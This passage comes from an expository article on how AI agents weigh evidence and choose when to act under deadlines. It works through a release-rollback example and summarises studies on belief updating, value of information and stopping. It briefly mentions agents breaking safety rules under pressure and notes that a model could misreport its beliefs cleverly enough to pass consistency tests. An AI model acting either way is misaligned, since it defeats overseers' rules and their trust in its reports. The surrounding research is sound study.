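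GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their earlier answers when those were visible, and GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice. The researchers couldn't measure overweighting for o1-preview because they couldn't access its probabilities. All these models are old, and the questions needed no investigation. An agent that has spent an hour on a diagnosis has more reason to trust its earlier conclusion, because the conclusion may summarise evidence that is no longer in its context. Gemma didn't have this reason, since it could see the whole question both times.

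The same boost may help explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found when models reasoned without new evidence, since those models were also reading their own earlier text. The boost could make an incident agent behave inconsistently. After writing that the release is at fault, the agent might give too little weight to three quiet monitors, then drop the diagnosis when an engineer with no new information asks, "Are you sure?"

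### Why an agent won't move

An agent that keeps blaming the release may have stopped looking for evidence, may be giving contrary evidence too little weight, or may be defending what it has already written. Each cause needs a different fix, and a tester can use the release monitor to distinguish them. The tester shows the agent one alert, which warrants a 30% probability of a fault, has it write down a diagnosis, and then copies the run several times.

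In one copy, the agent chooses whether to check two more monitors, both of which are quiet. In another, it receives both readings without asking, and the correct answer is 2%. If the agent answers 2% when it is given the readings but doesn't check the monitors when it has the choice, it has committed prematurely, and a required list of checks should help. If it stays at 15% after receiving the readings, a longer search won't fix the problem.

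A third copy contains the same two readings but attributes the diagnosis to a colleague. If the estimate falls to 2%, the agent was holding on to the diagnosis because it was its own, and a fresh session given the evidence without the old conclusion should do better. If the estimate stays at 15%, authorship made no difference, and the tester should check whether the agent underreacts to quiet monitors even when it has no diagnosis to defend.

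## When to act and when to wait

After one alert, the release has a 30% chance of being faulty. Whether the agent should roll it back depends on how harmful it would be to roll back a working release, compared with leaving a faulty one in place.

### One belief, two decisions

Suppose a needless rollback costs 1 unit and a fault left in place costs 10. Rolling back has an expected cost of 0.70, because 70% of such releases are sound. Leaving the release in place has an expected cost of 2.96. The agent should roll back, even though the release is probably fine. The two expected costs are equal at the action threshold:

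action threshold = cost of needless action / (cost of needless action + cost of missed fault)

The threshold here is 1/11, or about 9%. If a rollback would also wipe out an hour of customers' orders, the harm from a needless one might be 20. The threshold would then be 20/30, or about 67%, and the agent should leave the release alone.

An action therefore reveals little about how an agent weighed the evidence. When a rollback causes little disruption, any agent with an estimate above 9% will roll back, even one with a reaction coefficient of only 0.35, so a hasty-looking rollback doesn't prove overreaction. An agent that answers 60% will correctly hold if a rollback would be very disruptive, and its action won't show that its coefficient is 1.6. To infer a belief from actions alone, a tester has to vary how disruptive each choice is and find the point where the agent switches.

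A model's probability estimate shouldn't change when only the consequences of an error change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this by asking models about 200 cases from 20 datasets, such as whether a particular student would drop out. They kept the evidence fixed and varied how bad each of the two errors would be, which moved the threshold for acting between 9% and 91%. When six small models answered without reasoning first, mentioning the stakes shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points, after allowing for random variation. The models also often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated.

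In another test, half of the prompts left out one or both costs. The models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. An incident agent told to "roll back if necessary" has neither cost, so it has no threshold to apply and should ask for both.

### What another check is worth

The agent could also wait for a second monitor's result. If the second monitor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, an alert would raise the probability of a fault to 77%, and no alert would lower it to 8.6%.

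| Cost of a needless rollback | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost after the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roll back | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 20 | Leave it | 2.96 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

When a rollback causes little loss, the check has almost no value. An alert would only confirm the decision to roll back, and no alert would leave the probability of a fault so close to the 9% threshold that the two actions would have almost the same expected loss. If a missed fault caused a loss of 12 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 7.7%, and the agent would roll back regardless of the result, so the check would have no value. When a rollback causes a large loss, an alert would change the decision and greatly reduce the expected loss.

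These values leave out the damage a fault does while the agent waits for the check. Suppose a fault does its 10 units of damage evenly over an hour and the check takes two minutes. Waiting then adds a third of a unit of damage whenever the release is faulty and the check catches it, which averages 0.08 units. When a rollback does little harm, that is twice the value of the check, so the agent shouldn't wait for it. If rollbacks are more harmful, the agent would leave the release running without a check, so the delay only reduces the check's value from 0.96 to 0.88.

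This calculation covers only the next check, which can be a mistake. If there is time for two checks, the agent can run the second whenever the first is quiet, and two quiet readings would lower the probability to 2%. When rollbacks do little harm, the option of two checks is worth 0.45, or 0.34 after subtracting the loss from delay. So the agent should wait if it can run two checks, even though one alone isn't worth waiting for.

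*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the same point about agents deciding whether to escalate a problem to another agent. An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores the option of continuing after that. The best policy is found by working backwards from the last step and comparing, at each step, the loss from escalating now with the loss from getting more evidence and then choosing again. The paper also warns against misreading the martingale property, which is that a rational agent expects no change in its belief on average. Waiting still has value because the agent can choose a different action for each result.

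*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that can ask the user a question before acting. Their agent weighed the expected benefit of an answer against the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat agents with hand-tuned confidence thresholds. Those thresholds need retuning for each task because a fixed threshold doesn't reflect the stakes.

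In most real tasks, nobody knows the probabilities needed for this calculation. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a way to estimate the value of each option directly. At each decision point, the researchers copied the environment, tried every permitted option for one turn, and then let the same agent finish each copy. Ordinary records can't provide this comparison because they include only the outcome of the option the agent chose.

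Having more information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but gathering it can do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents with time-travel puzzles in which they can't change anything they have already observed. In one of them, looking at a photo lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Similarly, a diagnostic that restarts a server during an outage could erase the evidence or make the fault worse.

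### Reversible steps

If an agent can easily undo an action, taking it needlessly does less harm, so the agent needs less evidence to act. The two rollbacks differ only in how easily they can be undone. An engineer can redeploy code in minutes but may never recover lost orders.

An agent can often carry out just the reversible part of an action. When a full rollback would be disruptive, the agent could send most users to the old version for two minutes and leave the database alone. If this causes 0.02 units of damage and prevents a third of a unit when the release is faulty, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a fault is above 6%. A few users should stay on the new release so the monitors can still measure it. When the next reading arrives, the agent can complete the rollback or restore the traffic.

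A step is reversible in practice only if someone goes back to undo it, and undoing it takes more work. The database agent that kept withdrawing its fixes needed another production deployment each time.

### Thresholds that fall as time runs out

In 1945 Abraham Wald proposed a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* describes it as the first attempt to solve this "stopping problem". Wald's sequential test adds up the log likelihood ratios as evidence arrives and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower boundary. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which uses the test to end debates between language models, gives the boundaries as

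upper boundary = log[(1 − *β*) / *α*]

lower boundary = log[*β* / (1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is the acceptable rate of false positives and *β* the acceptable rate of misses. If a team accepts rates of 5% and 10%, it judges a release faulty when the combined likelihood ratio reaches 18 and sound when the ratio falls to about 0.105. One alert gives a ratio of 8, so monitoring continues. Two alerts give 64 and two quiet readings give 0.05, either of which ends the test. One of each gives 1.8, so the test continues. The test ends after two readings for 82% of sound releases and 68% of faulty ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

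The test doesn't include base rates, the costs of errors or a deadline. An agent that has all three should set its boundaries as probabilities and move them as time runs out. With cheap rollbacks and two-minute checks, the best boundaries are:

| Checks still possible | Leave the release if the probability is below | Roll back if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.2% | 51% |
| One | 1.3% | 28% |
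| None | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Between the boundaries, the agent should keep checking. With two checks left, a 30% probability isn't high enough to act on, because more evidence could prevent a needless rollback, but it is high enough with only one check left. The boundaries meet at the action threshold when no more evidence can arrive. An agent that becomes more willing to act near a deadline may therefore be behaving correctly, without any change in how it weighs evidence.

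*Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) proves that the best threshold also falls over time for a large class of uncertain deadlines. The uncertainty can come from the deadline itself or from the decision-maker's poor sense of elapsed time. An incident agent can face both, since an engineer may demand an answer at any moment and the agent may not know how long it has been working.

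The threshold needn't fall gradually. In one experiment described in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the optimal threshold stayed flat for most of each trial and then dropped quickly. The debate system uses a simpler rule, keeping Wald's boundaries fixed and stopping after at most six or eight rounds. If neither boundary has been crossed by then, it marks the result as a best effort. The label is useful because it distinguishes a conclusion from an answer given only because time ran out.

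### When the best answers arrive late

Reasoning takes time too, and a better answer is useless if it misses the deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies this problem in simulated laboratories that make optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). A model receives noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept it. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample by default.

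The simulation has 42 equally likely hidden states and known measurement noise, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that each sample was good. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing, apart from a tiny handling penalty. The threshold for accepting a sample is therefore almost exactly a 50% probability that it is good. An answer that agrees with the fallback decision adds no value, even if it arrives quickly.

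The main tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, either answering directly or with thinking switched on. With no deadline on the answers, thinking reduced the average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the loss in the direct answers came from asking to continue work when the best choice was to accept. The model had to work out from the durations and cutoff in the prompt that no time remained for another measurement. Higher thinking effort brought no detectable further gain and made the slowest answers slower.

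A new set of 600 cases added deadlines and allowed only acceptance or rejection. With a 60-second deadline, thinking before answering had an advantage of 0.123 over answering directly. The advantage was only 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline, which 54.5% of the thinking answers met. In one case, the direct answer was to reject a sample that had a 99.98% chance of being good. The thinking answer was to accept it, but that answer missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the system rejected the sample.

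The model gave a new answer for each deadline in that test, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the deadline had discarded good answers or produced different ones. They then collected one answer of each type for 1,200 more decisions, with a 60-second limit in the prompt, and used the recorded arrival times to see which answers would have met shorter deadlines. With a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of the thinking answers arrived on time. Those answers gained an average of 0.051 over rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have gained 0.251.

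This makes a common way of evaluating models misleading. Someone who measures quality and speed separately would multiply the average gain of all thinking answers, 0.1605, by the on-time rate, 0.4525, and predict a gain of 0.073 per decision. The actual gain was 0.023. The difference is

overestimate = share on time × share late × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers)

or 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.200, which is about 0.05. Multiplying the two averages works only if late and on-time answers are equally valuable. When Barazandeh and colleagues made the prediction separately within groups of similar decisions, it was still about twice the gain that thinking delivered.

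The model chose how much to think, and 96% of its on-time "thinking" answers used no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of a word) gained 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. The extra thinking may not have created the extra value, because the model may have thought longer about cases where a good answer was worth more. Late answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 compared with 0.066) in a repeat with 300 new decisions. But the repeat didn't confirm the main run's finding that direct answers do better than thinking at this deadline.

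The researchers didn't detect the effect in the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's average loss was 0.062 when it answered directly and 0.047 when it could think, so its direct answers were almost as good as Haiku's thinking answers. Its advantage from thinking grew by only 0.015 between the short and long deadlines, which could be chance, though the tests can't rule out a small effect.

Stronger models can still lose value when there is a deadline. In a comparison of four models, weighted towards hard decisions, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 per decision when time didn't matter, but only 0.047 when they had to arrive within 2.1 seconds. Its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. Sonnet answering directly delivered the most value within 2.1 seconds, 0.284 per decision.

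An agent is more likely to miss a deadline when its server is busy. On one graphics processor running Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled the total output but cut the share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent that is fast enough in a quiet test may therefore be too slow during an outage, when many alerts can fire at once.

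The choice of fallback matters as much as the model's speed. When the researchers rescored the answers as if a late one led to acceptance, the usual calculation understated the advantage of thinking at some deadlines instead of overstating it. In the release example where rollbacks cause little loss, leaving the release alone is the right fallback before any alert. After an alert, leaving it alone causes an average loss 2.26 higher than rolling back, so the fallback should switch to a rollback when the alert fires. A reversible fallback also lets the system use late answers. If the system rolls back provisionally and the agent later finds that the release was sound, an engineer can restore the release.

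One remedy is to request a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time, then use the thinking answer if it arrives in time and the direct answer if it doesn't. On recorded answers, this beat the better of the two modes used alone by a small 0.0077 per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

### Agents without a clock

To lower its threshold at the right moment, an agent needs to know how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used as much time as it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. The agents had no clock. Some were told the time limit only at the start, while others were also told the remaining time at every turn.

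GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when it was given only the initial time limit, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when it also had a countdown. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents with a countdown accepted them far more often. When the limit was set in turns (five to nine) instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so it could negotiate under a limit when it was able to count what remained.

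Lack of a clock is only part of the explanation. In another condition, agents got a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency, but couldn't see how much time was left. They still closed more deals than agents with a countdown. So the countdown group had the information it needed but made too little use of it.

The urgency reminder didn't teach the agents good timing either. It stayed the same throughout, so it could have made them readier to settle at every stage, whereas a good threshold for settling falls as time runs out. Being readier to settle helps when most negotiations end without a deal. But an incident-response agent with the same reminder might roll back sooner regardless of the consequences, which would be harmful if a needless rollback destroyed customers' orders.

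Follow-up tests in May 2026 produced different results for different models:

| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial limit only | 16% | 43% | 2% |
| Countdown | 35% | 70% | 24% |
| Told to track time itself | 14% | 56% | 36% |

Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped the two larger models a little, but less than a countdown did. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so its results provide little evidence about its sense of time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on spent so long thinking that it ran out of time after a few messages. All these models are well behind the current ones, and Sehgal and colleagues did not compare them with humans. The results are still a good reason to tell an agent how much time remains at each step, and to check that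 its decisions change as time runs down.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tasks where the environment keeps changing while the model thinks. Under high time pressure, the "Synchronous" baseline lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. On unfamiliar tasks, two methods that trained models to reason under real-time limits averaged 83% and 61% of the available reward, while two methods without this training averaged 18%.

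### Telling a model to hurry

Urgent wording at the start of a question has a mild effect on models' answers. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. On the science questions it rose for five of the six models, by up to 4.2 percentage points, or about eight of the 198 questions in that set. There was no real deadline, and models were not penalized for ignoring the request.

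Asking a model to hurry partway through its reasoning can reduce accuracy much more than asking at the start. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted "Please answer faster" into the reasoning of models working on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, mainly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. Timing may not be the only reason for the difference between the two studies, since they used different models and problems. But a model that gets the request at the start can plan a shorter solution instead of abandoning a long one before it reaches an answer.

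Forcing a model to stop reasoning early doesn't guarantee a quick answer. On hard problems, some models then continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer than usual. A system with a strict deadline should therefore limit the length of the answer as well as the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with corrections to the problem, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model treated the correction as doubtful and failed to use it properly. Adding a note, written as if by the model, that the user had verified the correction solved this on the easier mathematics problems. The failure resembles an agent neglecting a late alert. However, the corrections were certain to be true, so the experiment shows whether models accept new facts but not how much weight they give to uncertain evidence.

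Jiang and Tang (2026) found in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that pressure can also weaken rule-following, but their tests combined urgency with tasks that agents couldn't complete within the rules.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much weight a model gives to evidence under time pressure. They measure deals, rewards, accuracy, answer length or the value of decisions, all of which can change while the reaction coefficient stays the same. *BeliefScope* (2026) has the most useful design because it separates the effects of evidence and pressure on a model's stated probability, choice and action. The same comparison could use a deadline as the pressure.

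The release-monitor test described earlier would suit this experiment because it records a probability and an action, and estimates separate weights for the base rate and the signal. Half of the runs would have a real deadline. Urgent wording would appear in half of the runs with a deadline and half of those without. The deadline and the wording need separate tests because, as *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, a time limit doesn't necessarily create pressure. A five-second limit doesn't constrain a model that needs two seconds. The tester should measure how long each model takes without a limit, then set the deadline at, say, half that time.

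The runs without urgent wording need a neutral message of the same length, since any added text might change the answers. The tester should also keep late answers, because discarding them would remove the most carefully reasoned ones and make the rest look like a change in judgment. With 400 reports in each condition, and answers as scattered as in the earlier test, the tester could measure a change in the weight given to the signal to within about 0.08.

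| Result under time pressure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The weight on the signal rises | The agent exaggerates alerts |
| The weight on the base rate falls | The agent neglects how rare faults are |
| Both weights fall | The agent stays too close to 50% |
| Neither weight changes, but rollbacks increase | The agent has lowered its action threshold |

A deadline that prevents an agent from reasoning might make it underreact to evidence rather than overreact. In one example from the protein experiments, Gemma had to answer without reasoning and changed its belief only about 17% as much as the evidence warranted. Urgent wording might instead make an agent act sooner without changing its belief. The laboratory simulation could test the first prediction with one extra question, asking the models how likely each sample is to be good. The researchers already know the exact probability but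 asked the models only for a decision.

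## Judging evidence well and acting on it badly

An agent sees the release alert and correctly puts the chance of a fault at 30%. A needless rollback would do little harm, so the agent should roll back at anything above 9%. Instead it keeps opening logs until customers have been without service for an hour. A second agent watches a quiet release, correctly puts the chance at 1.2%, and rolls back anyway. Both agents have a reaction coefficient of 1 and the best possible expected Brier score. The martingale test and excess movement would not detect these mistakes either, because all these measures use an agent's stated probabilities, not its actions.

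### Questions nobody can answer

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) studied agents that act too soon. He asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web (which couldn't show it the future price), or tell the client that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment and treats declining as correct.

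Given only the question, the models answered 6.5% of the time. Two past prices raised this to 14.8%, and a professional-looking panel of market indicators raised it to 54.0%. With a panel for the wrong asset, they answered only 3.5% of the time, so a block of figures alone wasn't enough to make them answer. The models read the panels accurately, getting 858 of 859 answers right on questions that a panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6.

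A second experiment, with 24 cases, tested whether the figures had to be true. Aggarwal took the false figures from the same asset on a different date, so they looked plausible.

| What the model saw | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Real prices and two real indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators invented | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure invented | 36.8% |

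The models couldn't tell the panels apart, so even a perfect agent in their position would have treated them alike. The result does rule out the idea that the models had picked up useful information from the real indicators. If the models made an error, it was letting any such panel change the decision.

The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models produced most of the effect, answering 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether real or invented. Four models never answered, although one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave unreadable output. Three others answered nearly every time.

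On further questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4. These rates don't seem to be fixed traits of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none of the 24 questions with the short panel in the earlier experiment. Here it answered 62 of 72, including at least 14 of the 24 on cryptocurrencies, where the panel had the same format as before. Aggarwal attributes such differences to the choice of cases.

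### Did belief stay the same?

The rate of answering rose by 48 points, but the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Aggarwal concludes that the models fail in deciding whether to act, not in what they believe. But his prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer. If the averages use only those probabilities, the first comes from about 31 answers and the second from about 257. In that case, they can't show that a model kept its belief while changing its action, because models that declined to answer never stated a probability.

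In another, more informative test, he told the models to classify each question as predictable or not before acting. With the full panel, they called the question unpredictable 90% of the time, and the share they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. Across the bare and full-panel questions, models went on to answer in only 4 of the 910 cases where they had called a question unpredictable. So they could make the judgment and nearly always acted on it once they had stated it. Without the instruction to classify, they seem not to have made the judgment at all, which is a milder fault than making it and ignoring it.

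### Is an answer near 50% a mistake?

If Aggarwal counts only answers at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. About six in seven of the "commitments" were thus close to a coin flip, which is what a well-informed forecaster would say. If the outcome is a coin flip, an answer 7.7 points from 50% has an expected Brier score only 0.006 worse than an answer of 50%. Whether such an answer does any harm depends on how the client uses it, and the prompt doesn't mention any consequences. Still, declining a question and then answering it because of a panel that doesn't help is inconsistent.

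The answers scored worse than this calculation predicts, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. Prices rose 35% of the time when models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, and 67% of the time when they gave 35% to 45%. The likely reason is that the models, which agreed with each other 90% of the time, mostly followed recent trends in a period when trends happened to reverse. Reversing the models' calls would therefore probably not be a reliable way to predict these prices.

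Some of the other questions were partly predictable. The weather panel included a rain forecast for ten days ahead, which has some predictive value, so a model that repeated its 24% chance of rain may have been right to answer. Aggarwal acknowledges this and calls weather his weakest test. He also didn't check the sports questions against results. He is the study's only author, and he chose the margin for calling real and invented panels equivalent after seeing the estimate, so the study needs independent replication.

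### Teaching a small model to decline

Aggarwal then tried to train the missing step into Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Matching cases had a panel that settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. After training, the model answered none of the original 40 questions at any level of evidence, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 9%. It still answered questions that the data could settle.

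Aggarwal checked whether the model had only learned to refuse questions about the future. He gave it 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and 54 unanswerable questions about the present or past, such as what a hidden die had shown. The model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

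The trained model did much worse when the answer format left no room for reasoning. With a template that asked only for a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across the training runs. On unanswerable questions, the model often requested a pointless search instead of declining, which still avoided a bad decision. But in one run of a variant trained on 516 cases, it answered all 48 questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, with probabilities averaging 18.5 percentage points from 50%. The template also offered a search tool, which the looser format didn't, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause.

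Training also made the model's probabilities unreliable. The example answers used only 10% and 90%, and with the strict template the model was 84% confident on average but only 57% accurate. Even when the model acted correctly, an operator couldn't usefully compare its probabilities with an action threshold.

### Searching a source that has stopped working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act too late. The agents had up to eight actions to answer a question that needed two facts, using a search tool that covered ten paragraphs. In some runs, the researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether it was useful, then discarded the copy.

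Every agent whose judgments were recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognized useful results. When they first saw a paragraph with a fact they needed, they called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on only 1 of 292 questions, and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the rest, they searched until they ran out of actions.

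Claude Haiku 4.5 often kept searching when it could have answered correctly from memory. When software made it answer after five useless results, it got 114 of 284 questions right from memory, but when left alone, it answered only one of them.

The agents may have kept searching because they estimated that it would improve their chance of success. The researchers asked additional copies of the agents to estimate the chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the chance from continuing, so wrong estimates may be part of its problem. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

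### Two histories of the same length

An agent that stops late in a run may be responding to a long series of useless results, or only to how late it is. The two are hard to separate because a series of failures gets longer as time passes. Zhang and colleagues separate them by comparing different histories at the same step.

Take two groups of runs, each with five search results so far. In the first group, the agent judged all five useless. In the second, it judged the second result useful and the other four useless. Every run has used the same number of actions and has just produced a useless result, but the current series of failures is five long in the first group and three long in the second. If an agent now answers in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, its time-matched contrast is

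0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40

An agent that gives up after five searches, whatever it finds, would answer equally often in both groups, so its contrast would be zero. A simpler measure compares stopping after four or five failures with stopping after one or two. On that measure, a simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on time scored +0.5 and appeared to respond to evidence.

A negative contrast means that the agent answers more often when it has seen something useful. That can be sensible, since it has more to base an answer on, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each extra useless result separately from the effect of an earlier useful one. For the three smaller models (7 to 8 billion parameters), an extra useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

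### Telling the agent and making it stop

The basic prompt didn't mention a limit on actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so searching on could have been reasonable. The researchers tried supplying what the agents might have lacked. The table gives the time-matched contrast for each change:

| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
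| Budget stated, with a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Budget and a price for each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Prompt says to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Software enforces that rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Telling the three smaller models their budget got them to answer, but mostly on their last action. When the budget was 16 actions instead of eight, they answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, searched the failing source about twice as many times, and were no more accurate. Waiting until the deadline is reasonable when searches carry no penalty, but the smaller models still waited when each search lost them 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1.

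The enforced rule has a positive contrast by design, so accuracy is the better test of whether it helps. Averaged over six conditions, including ones where the tool recovered or never failed, the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the rule enforced, doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer.

Part of that gain came from making agents stop. When the researchers replaced the agents' judgments with random ones with the same share of "useless" verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B kept about three-quarters of its improvement and Llama-3.1-8B about half, while Qwen3-8B kept only a fifth. For Qwen2.5-7B, which often answered too early, stating the budget helped more than the rule (33% accuracy compared with 24%), and the two together reached 37.5%.

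The number five also suited this test because tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. In an extra condition where tools recovered after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points. A team would have to set the number based on how often its own tools recover.

Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in line with the evidence, and it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it. Switching on reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop too early instead of too late. When the tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning and 11% without. But with reasoning, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

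### Pictures and stock picks

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) gave eight GPT models a choice between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. Each model made six choices about the same stock and saw the stock's result after each one.

If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when *p* is above 80%. After *n* results, *k* of them gains, the correct probability is

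*p* = 1 / (1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*))

This gives 75% when gains lead losses by one and 90% when they lead by two. To earn the most money, a model should therefore buy only when gains lead by at least two.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a crying athlete or a happy man with a pile of money, and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the gloomiest pictures and about 52% after the most cheerful. Zheng puts the effect at 16.8 points after adjusting for other influences. That figure is ten times the effect of moving up one tenth in cheerfulness, but the gloomiest and most cheerful tenths are nine steps apart, so the effect should be about 15 points. The models' average stated probability that the stock was good stayed near 50% whatever the picture,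 close to the Bayesian answer.

In the main experiment, however, models stated a probability only after seeing the stock's result, several messages after the picture, so the experiment didn't measure what they believed when they chose. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the pictures also shifted beliefs slightly, but they still affected choices much more.

Even without pictures, the models' choices differed greatly from those their stated probabilities implied, and telling the models to use only their stated probability didn't close the gap. A preference for risk may explain some of this, since it would lower the 80% threshold, but it shouldn't depend on a picture of an athlete. The GPT-5 models were less affected than the older ones.

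### Do choices fit stated beliefs?

Outside an experiment like Zheng's, a tester rarely knows an agent's threshold and so can't infer the agent's belief from its choice alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point.

The medical tests by Yamin and colleagues don't require a threshold. The researchers found information in models' decisions that the models' stated probabilities had left out. They also checked whether choices shift consistently towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient as the stated probability rises. The shift was clear in 9 of 16 combinations of model and medical task. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, went against it. The stated probabilities therefore partly explain the choices.

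Random error might account for some of the missing information. If a stated probability is a noisy reading of a stable belief, a decision made in a separate context is a second reading, and two readings predict better than one. Averaging several answers to the same question would show how much of the gap comes from noise.

Passing these tests wouldn't prove that an agent reports its real belief. An agent that stated random numbers and acted at random would show no missing information, because neither its numbers nor its actions would give the tester any information about the patient. A model that misreported its beliefs cleverly enough could pass both tests.

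### Why belief and action come apart

One possible reason is that the prompt leaves the payoffs unclear. This fits Aggarwal's study well, since his models couldn't know whether a near-50% answer was worse than none. It doesn't fit Zheng's study, which stated every payoff, or the tests by Yamin and colleagues that stated the costs. In those tests, when the six small models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply.

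Alternatively, the agent may act on a different belief from the one it states. The medical tests support this, subject to the doubt about noise. It would also explain why Llama-3.1-8B kept searching when its reported estimates favoured answering, because those estimates came from copies of the conversation. The explanation is less natural when a model states a number and contradicts it in the same reply.

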